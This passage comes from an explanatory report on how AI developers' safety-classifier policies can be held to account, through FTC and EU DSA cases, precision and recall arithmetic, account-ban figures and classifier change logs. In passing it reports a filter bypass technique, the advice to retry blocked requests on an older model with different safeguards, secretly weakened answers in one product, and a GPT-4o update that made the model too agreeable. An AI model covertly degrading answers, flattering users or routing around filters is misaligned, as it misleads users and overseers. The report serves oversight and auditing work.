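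That figure covers only AI-written texts, so it measures the tool's recall and isn't directly comparable with a claim about overall accuracy. But a true accuracy of 98% on all types of text would be very hard to reconcile with missing nearly half of the AI-written material that customers cared about.

Workado settled, and the final order bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". The order dates to August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues*. The proposed version also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making such a claim. Under an order like this, a company can still make promises about its product, but it has to measure the product first.

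An earlier FTC case involved a product much closer to a safety classifier. NGL Labs ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and advertised "world class AI content moderation" that would combat cyberbullying. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the claim was false. The FTC wrote in *Anonymous messaging app targeting teens* (2024) that the AI often failed to filter out harmful language and bullying. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and accept a ban on misrepresenting what its AI could filter. The settlement also covered other serious allegations, including fake messages and misuse of children's data, so the sum doesn't show what a false claim about a filter would cost by itself.

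Both cases concerned advertising and ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive. A hazard taxonomy contains no claims like "98 percent" or "world class", so the FTC might have trouble proving that reasonable readers took it as a promise.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon that could kill more than 50 people. These developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their "implementation of, or compliance with," that framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

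SB 53 could apply to a classifier policy if the developer's safety framework relies on the classifier. For instance, a developer could violate the law by writing that a filter enforces its chemical-weapons constitution on all traffic when it knows that some traffic bypasses the filter. The law would not cover a policy on profanity or homework help, and a developer that honestly overestimated its filter would probably have a defence.

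Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act regulates both how companies describe their rules and how they apply them. Providers of intermediary services, such as social networks, must explain in their terms how they restrict what users post, including by automated means. They must enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". A social network that removed posts with Llama Guard would have this duty, along with a separate one to report on the accuracy of its automated moderation. A wrong classification wouldn't by itself break the law, because even a diligent operator's filter can make mistakes. It is less clear how far Article 14 covers chatbots, because the Act was written for services that carry or store other people's content.

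None of these laws appears to have led to a public ruling on a classifier policy. NGL is the closest case, but the statement that mattered there was an advertising slogan. Outsiders can therefore hold a developer to its public statements in principle, but this is mostly untested for classifier policies.

Governments may also have trouble forcing a developer to publish its policy. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the requirements compelled companies to express views on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

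The ruling doesn't protect false statements that a company chooses to make to sell a product. A law requiring companies to disclose their rules about nerve agents might also survive more easily than one about hate speech, since there is little political dispute over whether to block recipes for them. But many classifier policies also cover hate speech and election misinformation, and a law requiring companies to publish those policies could face the same objection.

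### Does liability reward silence?

If critics and regulators can use a published policy against its author, a cautious developer may decide to publish less. Imagine three companies with equally unreliable filters. One writes that its filter blocks all requests for nerve agent recipes, another writes that it takes safety very seriously, and the third writes nothing. The FTC presumes that the first company's express claim is material, but it generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration or honest opinion. The most informative company therefore takes the greatest legal risk. It also risks the most embarrassment, as in SpecEval, where only developers with their own published rules got a score for breaking them.

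The objection is partly right. A company that makes no safety claims faces little risk under deception law, and after *X Corp.* a state might struggle to compel it to speak. But companies that sell chatbots to schools can hardly avoid discussing safety. Once a company calls its product safe for teenagers, keeping the rules private offers less protection, because the FTC also treats a claim as deceptive if it omits information needed to keep it from misleading people. The FTC took action against NGL even though the company's claim about its moderation was general.

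Contrary to the objection, a policy can also state a precise rule without making a strong promise. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 was precise enough for an auditor to test the filter on debugging requests, but it warned of some false positives, so a customer would have trouble arguing that it had promised none. If the company had written only that it was committed to responsible cybersecurity, it would have gained little extra legal protection, and the auditor would have had nothing to test.

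## Which error rates would show that a policy is enforced?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires companies to publish error rates for automated moderation, mostly on social media. Article 15(1)(e) requires online services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use to moderate content. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break those indicators down by official EU language. Since July 2025, companies have had to use a standard template from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The template covers accuracy, precision and recall, and the method behind each figure.

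AI developers are starting to come under these rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers some features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, although Anthropic says the template does not always suit such a service. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. But Article 42(2), in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, names only very large online platforms, so OpenAI may not have to break down ChatGPT's figures by language.

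### What the platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025 and come from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Here are some of the figures, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
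|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |

YouTube reported that its tools were almost 99% accurate on user content and that they caught 0.15% of violations. Both figures can be true. Let V be the share of violating items in the pool on which a company measured its tools. The tools miss V × (1 − recall) of the pool. They correctly remove V × recall, and for every correct removal they make (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. The two kinds of error add up to 1 − accuracy, so

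V = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For YouTube's user content, V, the share of posts that break the rules, is about 1.1%, or roughly 10,800 in a million posts. The tools would catch about 16 of these and wrongly remove two or three harmless posts. Accuracy would still be 98.9%, because the tools would correctly leave about 989,000 harmless posts alone.

The same applies to Facebook's figures. Its tools missed 48% of violations, but if fewer than 1% of posts broke the rules, those misses lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Meta appears to have rounded accuracy to two decimal places, so a reduction that small would still give 1.00.

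TikTok reports far higher recall than YouTube, but the last column suggests that the two companies measured different things. If TikTok's figures come from one pool of posts, 96% of that pool broke the rules, so it cannot have been a random sample of what people post. It may have consisted of posts that TikTok's systems had already flagged. In that case, the 93.8% recall measures how the tools handle flagged posts and leaves out violations that nobody noticed. The template may encourage this by asking for recall "for automatically removed content", since nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone.

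Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same pool, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would require an accuracy of at least 88%. The company may have averaged results from several tools or used a different sample for each figure. Other platforms may have done the same, so the implied shares are rough.

Trujillo and colleagues do not explain YouTube's 0.15%, but write that the contrast with its figure for advertisements makes the metrics hard to interpret. YouTube may have counted only the removals its tools made without a person, while people may have removed many other violations that the tools had found. Without knowing the method, a reader can't tell whether 0.15% reflects a serious failure or an unusual definition.

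The figures by language were even less complete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation across platforms, but the template has not yet made error rates as easy to compare.

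### What "accuracy" can mean

The DSA does not define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, points out that a company can comply in three ways. It can have reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, report the share of decisions that it did not overturn after a complaint, or describe its accuracy in words without giving a number.

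Suppose a company removes a million posts in a year and restores 47,000 of them after complaints. Its tools were 95.3% accurate by the complaint method, which counts a removal as correct whenever the user accepted it, never saw the notice, or gave up on the form. If the company rejects more complaints the following year, its measured accuracy rises even though the tools are the same. Critics can't use the complaints to dispute the figure, because it is calculated from the number of complaints that succeeded.

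An error rate estimated from a random sample costs more than one based on complaints, because people have to review the sample, and it will be imprecise for less widely used languages. But it doesn't depend on who complained, so it can be checked against the record of complaints.

Companies can also choose the denominator of an error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* says that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, and that fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced was removed by mistake. Both rates describe the same errors. The first is more useful for judging whether a given removal was correct, and the second for estimating how likely a new post is to be removed by mistake. An AI developer can likewise report wrongful blocks as a share of all blocks or of all harmless requests.

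### Using appeals to test a target

Appeals are a bad way to estimate how many mistakes a company makes, because the people who appeal are not typical. Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can still prove that a company missed a target. Suppose the company from the last example had declared in advance that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong:

1. A 3% error budget on 1,000,000 removals allows 30,000 wrong ones.
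2. The company reversed 47,000 removals, so by its own judgment it made at least 47,000 mistakes, or 4.7%.
3. Some of those reversals may themselves have been mistaken. The company stays within its budget only if at most 30,000 were right, which means that at least 17,000 of the 47,000, or 36.2%, were wrong.

So the company missed its target unless it was wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted. Any wrongful removals that users didn't appeal would only add to the 47,000. The check can also show a miss before every appeal is decided. If there will eventually be 47,000 reversals, the count passes 30,000 after about 64% of them.

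The argument depends on how the company keeps its records. Each reversal must concern one of the million removals, and the company must have rejudged the post by the same rules and on the same evidence. Reversals made because users supplied new information, or because the company had relaxed the policy, aren't admissions of error. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely reason for a company to fail the check, and that the company should rule them out first.

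That is a risk with the European data. For user content that YouTube removed on its own initiative under its terms, Trujillo and colleagues found 29.95 million removals in the company's report and 0.17 million in the EU's database of individual decisions. LinkedIn's figures were 4.01 million and 0.15 million. Nobody can calculate a rate of reversals without knowing which count is right. Matching counts would prove little by themselves, because companies supply both. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* that comparing two self-reported sources tests only whether they are consistent with each other.

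### Using reports to cap recall

User reports provide a similar check on recall. Suppose the company removed a million posts but left up another 140,000, which it removed later, after users reported them and it agreed that they had broken the rules all along. It therefore missed at least 140,000 violations.

The company can't have caught more than a million, because that is all it removed, so its recall was at most

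1,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 + 140,000) = 87.7%

The 47,000 reversed removals were not violations, so the company caught at most 953,000 violations, which lowers the ceiling to 87.2%. Violations that nobody reported would lower it further. If the company had declared a target of 95%, it could have missed at most about 52,600 violations, even if all million removals were correct. It would have met that target only if more than 62% of the confirmed reports were mistaken.

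This ceiling is easier to get wrong than the check on removals. The million has to include every violation the company removed, by any route. If a separate team removed another two million violating posts and the company left them out, true recall could be well above 87.7%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that companies usually have several such routes. AI developers usually have several too, since the main model may still refuse a request that the classifier misses. Developers therefore have to say whether their recall is for the classifier or for the whole system.

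### Why the target has to come first

The DSA requires companies to report their results but not to declare targets beforehand. If a company reports that 4.7% of its removals were wrong, it has been candid, but there is no declared target against which to judge that rate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that companies declare targets for precision and recall before the reporting period starts, and set them independently of their appeal records.

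Only an error-rate target fixed in advance can expose faulty moderation. Comparing a company's reversals with its own audit can expose a faulty audit or muddled records. Suppose reviewers recheck a random sample of removals and conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of all removals were wrong. If the company then reverses 6% of its removals, there is clearly a problem. But this will almost never happen, however bad the moderation tools are. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrong removals, so they can exceed the audit's limit only when the true error rate exceeds it too. With a sound audit, that happens at most 5% of the time. If the tools get worse, a sound audit finds more errors and the limit rises.

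But staying within the target doesn't show that the policy is enforced. A company may have few reversals because it makes few mistakes, or because its appeal form is hard to find, it rejects nearly every appeal, or its reviewers misread the policy in the same way as its tools. If only 2% of removals can be appealed, reversals cannot exceed a 3% target. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to label such a result "uninformative" and to decide beforehand when the label applies. The check also gives less protection to people who seldom appeal. If German speakers appeal often and Maltese speakers rarely do, the same error rate could push reversals past the target in German but go unnoticed in Maltese.

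Agarwal and colleagues concede that companies will set targets they can't miss, and suggest requiring them to publish the target they use internally. Customers would learn something even from a lax target. A school that reads "we aim to catch at least 60% of requests about self-harm" has learned more than it could from the category name, and may well look for another supplier.

The work has not been tried on real records, and the company being tested controls most of the inputs. But its arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check, and there would probably be many reversals to count. Agarwal and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years and that platforms overturned about 30% of them.

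### Counting what an AI filter misses

These checks work less well for AI filters, because chatbot users file fewer appeals and fewer reports of missed violations. A chemistry teacher whose question gets blocked is more likely to reword it than to appeal, and may have no way to appeal a single block. Strangers can see and report a violating post on social media, but the only witness to a missed violation in a private chat is usually the person who wanted the answer. Most confirmed misses will therefore come from paid testers, outside researchers and the developer's own later monitoring, and they will give only a very loose upper limit on the share of violations the filter catches.

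To measure recall properly, a developer has to look at traffic that the filter let through. Social media companies already do something like this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates how common violating content remains on its platforms, and puts adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. These estimates count what got past the filters, although they don't measure recall.

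The difficulty for AI developers is that violations can be much rarer. If one request in 10,000 violates the policy, a developer has to judge about 3 million randomly drawn requests to find 300 violations. It can then check how many of those 300 the filter caught.

Three hundred violations are enough for a useful estimate. If the filter missed 30 of them, the miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. If it missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a filter that misses 1% of violations has a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A report of no misses therefore means little unless it includes the number of violations tested. With only 30 violations and no misses, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

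Precision takes far less work to measure than the miss rate, since reviewers need only look at what the filter flagged. Reviewing a thousand flagged requests gives precision to within about three percentage points. Combined with the total number of flags, that also gives the false positive rate. This difference in effort is one innocent reason why developers publish figures on wrongful blocks more readily than figures on misses, as Anthropic did in January.

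Developers can reduce the human review needed to measure recall by having a second AI model read the 3 million requests. If that model wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, people have to check about 3,300 requests, which is manageable. People also read far fewer innocent users' conversations. But violations that the second model misses stay hidden, and two models trained on similar examples will probably miss similar things. Spot checks don't easily solve this. If people read 10,000 of the requests that both models passed and find no violations, the violation rate among all such requests could still be about three in 10,000. That would be about 900 violations in 3 million requests, three times the 300 the developer expected in total.

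Random sampling is impractical for the most dangerous subjects. If one request in 10 million seeks a nerve agent recipe, a developer would have to sample 3 billion requests to find 300. The developer has to write test requests instead and count how many the filter catches. Three hundred test requests are easy to produce, but the result applies only to requests like them, and a determined attacker will try something else. Sharma and colleagues' test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks had this limit. The result is still useful, as long as the developer doesn't present it as recall on real traffic.

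Measuring recall for each category and language takes far more data than measuring it overall. Llama Guard has fourteen categories and the EU has 24 official languages, which makes 336 combinations. Finding 300 violations for each would mean finding about 100,000 in total. If one request in 10,000 is a violation, that would take about a billion requests, even if the violations were evenly spread across the combinations. But an overall figure can hide a serious failure. A filter that catches 855 of 900 spam requests and 20 of 100 self-harm requests has an overall recall of 87.5%, yet it misses four in five of the requests that a school cares about most. As a reasonable compromise, Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring targets only where there is enough traffic to test them, and having the company publish the share of its categories and languages that the targets cover.

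### What Anthropic's account bans show

The best-known enforcement figures from an AI developer count banned accounts rather than error rates. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 in its January edition and 11.4 million for the following six months in its July edition. The table adds two earlier periods from the August and February editions of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) and its Platform Security page.

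| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

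These figures are good evidence that Anthropic acts against users on a large scale, so its usage policy has some practical effect. They also give a rough minimum for its error rate. If all 42,000 overturned bans were errors and dated from the first half of 2026, at least 0.37% of that period's bans were wrong. Some of those appeals probably concerned bans from 2025, a kind of mismatch that Agarwal and colleagues warn about, so even this minimum is approximate.

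Successful appeals don't set an upper limit on the number of wrongful bans. About 96.5% of the banned accounts produced no appeal in that period. Some belonged to people who knew they had broken the rules, but others may have belonged to people who just left, so the figures don't show that 99.63% of the bans were right. The 10.6% success rate also can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans to get 1.2 million wrongful ones, because people who believe they were wronged are more likely to appeal.

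The change in 2026 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Bans rose about eightfold from one half-year to the next, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made proportionately more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them. It had not declared an error budget, so nobody can tell whether 42,000 overturned bans was more than it considered acceptable.

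The figures are even weaker evidence about classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company also bans accounts for being created in an unsupported country or for breaking its terms of service, and the Hub doesn't separate these from bans for misuse. Bans are also decisions about accounts, not about the individual requests that a classifier evaluates. The table leaves out a chemistry teacher whose lesson plans trigger the biology filter every day, unless she loses her account. It also leaves out anyone who got a forbidden answer without being noticed.

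The Hub comes closest to publishing classifier figures in its data on child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such cases. It attributed 12,614 of them to matches with known images and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new ones. Those 2,018 reports show that the classifier finds material that matching can't. But they could cover nearly all the new material that users uploaded or a small part of it, and a rise next year could mean better detection or more abuse.

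### The figures a developer should publish

A customer can judge enforcement from a short list of figures if the developer gives them separately for each category and language. Here is an invented entry for German-language requests about self-harm over six months.

| Figure | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requests the filter read | 20,000,000 |
| Requests it flagged | 12,000 |
| Precision | 75% (72–78%), from 1,000 flagged requests |
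| False positive rate | 0.015%, or about 3,000 wrong flags |
| Recall on ordinary traffic | 90% (88–92%), from 100 misses found in 2,000,000 requests that passed |
| Recall on disguised requests | 75% (71–79%), from 400 test requests |
| Targets declared before the period | Recall on ordinary traffic of at least 85%, false positive rate of at most 0.02% |
| Blocks the developer conceded were wrong | 240 |
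| Misses it confirmed from reports and later monitoring | 130 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They cover only random sampling error, so the developer also has to explain its method, including how it chose the samples, who judged them, and which text of the policy the judges applied. If an AI model did the first reading of the 2,000,000 requests, the 100 misses are probably an undercount, which would put the true recall below 90%. The developer should state this beside the recall figure.

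The list omits accuracy because it would be close to 100% even with the filter switched off. The raw counts let readers check the other figures. About 9,000 of the 12,000 flags were right, and 100 misses in a tenth of the passed traffic imply about 1,000 overall. Together, these give the recall of 90%. A figure like Snapchat's 84% would not pass this kind of check.

A school could learn from this entry that the filter misses about one plain request in ten and one disguised request in four, and plan its supervision accordingly. The developer might have found only six violations in Maltese, and might not have tested some categories at all. It should publish those entries too, with a very wide interval or the words "not measured", because otherwise the school will assume that the German figures apply.

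## Can a reader tell which version of the filter a policy describes?

Published error rates describe the filter that the developer measured, and the developer can change that filter the next day without editing the policy. Take the invented service that receives a million requests, 1,000 of them violations. Its filter missed 100 violations and wrongly flagged about 4,000 permitted requests. Suppose that chemistry teachers complain and the developer raises the score at which the filter acts, so that wrong flags fall to about 1,000 and missed violations rise to 250. Recall has dropped from 90% to 75% and precision has risen from 18% to 43%, but the policy has not changed. The teachers are better off, but a regulator who relies on the policy and the old recall figure now has false assurance about how many violations the filter catches.

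The developer can also retrain the classifier, put a different main model behind it, or change what happens after a flag, as Anthropic did in June when it replaced Fable 5's secretly weakened answers with a visible fallback. Several filters can run under one policy at the same time. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* suggests that developers whose requests get blocked retry them with the older Sonnet 4, because it "uses different safety measures". Filters can also vary by platform. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service by default adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

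### When the main model changes

Some classifiers work from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally, rather than from the text itself, so an update to the main model can change their input. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how badly such changes could affect a classifier. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, then altered the embeddings of 2,000 other comments without retraining the classifier.

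A disturbance that the researchers describe as small cut the classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

But the researchers simulated the drift by adding random noise to the embeddings, shifting them or rotating them. They never compared two real versions of a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The disturbance may also be bigger than they say. They equate their noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but by their own formula they added noise of that size to each of 896 numbers whose typical size is only about 0.033, which would turn the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can fail while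 remaining confident, but poor evidence of how often an ordinary update would cause this.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining classifiers that rely on the main model's internal representations whenever that model changes. Llama Guard reads text, so it wouldn't need retraining for that reason. The first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system is a probe on Claude's internal activations, so an error rate measured with one Claude model may not hold for the next.

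### Tracing the filter in service to the one tested

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, asks whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. The researchers behind *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. They looked for three things:

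- a versioned name for the system that the developer evaluated
- a version identifier that customers can see through the API
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow an earlier safety claim

No provider documented the full chain.

The researchers also ran four small probes of live systems. They examined replies that steer a user away from a dangerous request without openly refusing, compared services that host the same model (DeepSeek V3), compared languages within a single service, and repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the researchers couldn't determine the cause. If a service refuses a request in the first week and answers it in the fourth, the provider may have changed the model, its instructions, the filter or the routing between servers. An outsider can't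 rule out any of these, because no public information ties the service to a particular tested version. Differences between languages may not involve an update, since an unchanged classifier can perform worse in Maltese than in German.

Abraham and Bucknall scored a separate sample of nine developers and seven hosts and found much the same gap.

| What the developer publishes | Developers, out of nine |
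|---|---|
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in the changelog | 2 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

The last row matters most for classifier policies. Developers apply one policy to a whole service, so a reader can't tell which version of the rules was in force during a test. Most changelogs record new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so a second scorer might have changed some of the counts. However, Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples before giving every developer a zero.

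Even a detailed safety report can leave it unclear which version was tested. Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which of these produced the scores.

OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint with some API responses and has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system behind it has changed. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months, keeping the account, location and settings constant. The name "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different fingerprints. The name with the fewest, a dated version of GPT-4o that customers would expect to stay fixed, returned 37.

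New hardware or serving software could also produce a new code, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI kept changing its filters. But the code changes so often that nobody can use it to detect a change in the filter. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint, and its newer API doesn't return one.

In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general responded. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. Without that information, a regulator who tests the service today can't be sure she is testing the fix.

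### What a useful change log records

A dated public record of changes would let readers tell which version of the filter a policy and its error rates describe. The developer in the invented example could publish the following entry after raising its threshold.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Date and platforms | March 14, all platforms |
| Policy | Version 3.2, unchanged |
| Classifier | Version 7, unchanged |
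| Threshold | Setting B replaces setting A, so the filter flags less |
| Main model and action after a flag | Unchanged |
| Reason | Teachers reported that the filter was blocking lesson plans |
| Wrong flags per million requests | About 4,000 before, 1,000 after |
| Missed violations per million requests | 100 before, 250 after |
| Earlier evaluations | Published recall of 90% no longer applies; now 75% |

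The entry needs to report both wrong flags and misses. If it reported only the fall in wrong flags, the change would look like pure improvement, even though the developer had accepted 150 more misses.

The developer could add a measure from *RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely: the share of requests for which two consecutive versions give different outcomes. In symbols,

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

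where g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it or blocking it. On the invented traffic, the new threshold frees 150 violations and about 3,000 permitted requests, so D is about 0.3%. On a fixed test set in which half the requests are violations, the same change would give a D of about 7.7%, because it affects 15% of violations but only 0.3% of everything else. The number is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also describes the test set.

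D is most useful for finding the requests that people should inspect. It doesn't show whether the new outcomes are better, and *RADE* notes that D misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If Anthropic had counted Fable 5's secretly weakened replies as answers, D would have been zero for them.

A developer might neglect the last field in the entry, assuming that a filter that passed a test in January will still pass after a minor update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* uses proofs and experiments to argue that testing a language model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. That result doesn't automatically apply to classifiers, but it's a good reason to rerun the test. If the developer doesn't report whether earlier results still hold, an auditor has to repeat her tests on a fixed schedule or treat her findings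 as possibly out of date.

Readers still have to trust the developer to log every change. They can't easily check from outside, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that software-only tests are unreliable even for detecting that a provider has swapped one model for another. The hosting company Replicate uses a stronger identifier, a code computed from each deployment's contents that changes whenever the contents do. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider in their sample that did this. Ristea and Mavroudis describe another option, secure hardware that could sign each response together with a record of the configuration that produced it, but running this at commercial scale would need key-management systems that don't yet exist for AI.

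### What developers log now

OpenAI comes closest to tying rules to a classifier version, with a free moderation tool that customers can use in their own products. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* names a dated classifier, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", and has sections on its policy definitions and evaluations, so a customer who requests that version by name knows which document applies. But OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page also offers "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can point to a new classifier at any time, and OpenAI's current guide uses that name.

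A customer who uses the floating name can end up with a different filter even if she never changes her threshold. In a copy of the guide on another website, OpenAI warns that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model, so customers who set thresholds based on its scores may need to recalibrate them. A score of 0.6 might mean a likely violation in one version and a borderline case in the next. OpenAI's own thresholds are also hard to find. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user complained that OpenAI doesn't provide the thresholds at which it flags content.

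Other developers announce changes but measure them inconsistently. In its changelog, guard software vendor Lakera (2026) lists updated moderation models and changes to its whitelist of phrases. Here is that entry beside two of Anthropic's announcements.

| Change | Reason | Effect on permitted requests | Effect on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, January 2026 | To reduce false positives | Fewer wrong flags, especially about weapons; no figure | No figure |
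| Anthropic, cyber filter, June 2026 | A reported bypass | More wrong flags; no figure | Over 99% of attempts with that technique blocked |
| Anthropic, biology filter, August 2026 | Too many harmless requests blocked | About 85% fewer fallbacks, correct ones included | No figure |

In each row, the developer gives a figure only for the error it was trying to reduce, or gives no figure at all. That is natural in an announcement, but it leaves out how the change affected the other type of error. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the classifier a version number. A date doesn't reliably identify the version, because the August filter reached the company's own services before it reached the cloud platforms. Two customers could therefore have tested "Fable 5 in August" and encountered different filters.

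The September update is even harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic released new models and safeguards in the same update, and the percentage doesn't separate their effects. A log with a field for each component would at least show which ones changed.

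Independent trackers can fill some of these gaps. ConductAtlas saves companies' governance documents, compares each new version with the last and publishes the differences. Its *Provision record* preserves an Anthropic clause under which classifiers "will be regularly updated" with data from monitoring, incident response and bug bounties. A tracker like this would catch an edit to the clause but not an update to the classifiers, so it would have recorded nothing when the invented developer raised its threshold.

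Someone has to keep sending the filter the same requests to notice a change in the filter itself. The journalist at Understanding AI did this on a small scale when he repeated his protein question to Fable 5. He learned that the filter's response had changed, but not whether Anthropic had retrained the classifier, moved the threshold or made an exception for that question.

### Changing a filter within hours

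Developers may object that an attack leaves no time to document a change to the filter. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its engineers shouldn't delay those fixes to measure recall in 24 languages. A detailed log entry might also alert other attackers to a technique before the fix has reached every platform.

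However, keeping a record needn't slow the fix. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform on which engineers never alter a released filter. They add each urgent patch as a new version alongside the old ones, direct traffic to it, and can return to an earlier version at once. Developers who work this way already have to distinguish the versions, so they have most of the information needed for the first half of a log entry.

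A developer can record a change first and publish it later. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose any change to a classifier within a fixed reporting window, whose length they don't specify, and repeat the full evaluation if refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly. A sensible compromise would be to publish a one-line notice within a day that the cyber filter has changed and its published error rates no longer apply. The developer could add the reason once it has deployed the fix everywhere, and the new error rates once it has measured them. The short notice would prevent most of the false assurance, because readers would know not to rely on the old figures, and it would give attackers very little information.

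Developers can also reasonably summarize changes to a filter, as long as they date each one. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. A quarterly summary that described only the filter in use at the end of the quarter would omit a filter change that brief. A researcher who had run tests while it was in effect would not learn from the summary why others couldn't reproduce her results. Developers can leave out routine server changes, which would make the important entries harder to find.

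The objection also applies mostly to tightening a filter. A developer that loosens one to please its customers, as in the invented example, is rarely responding to an emergency, so it usually has time to measure both kinds of error and publish the results before the change takes effect.

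## What would an outside auditor need to see, and what may stay secret?

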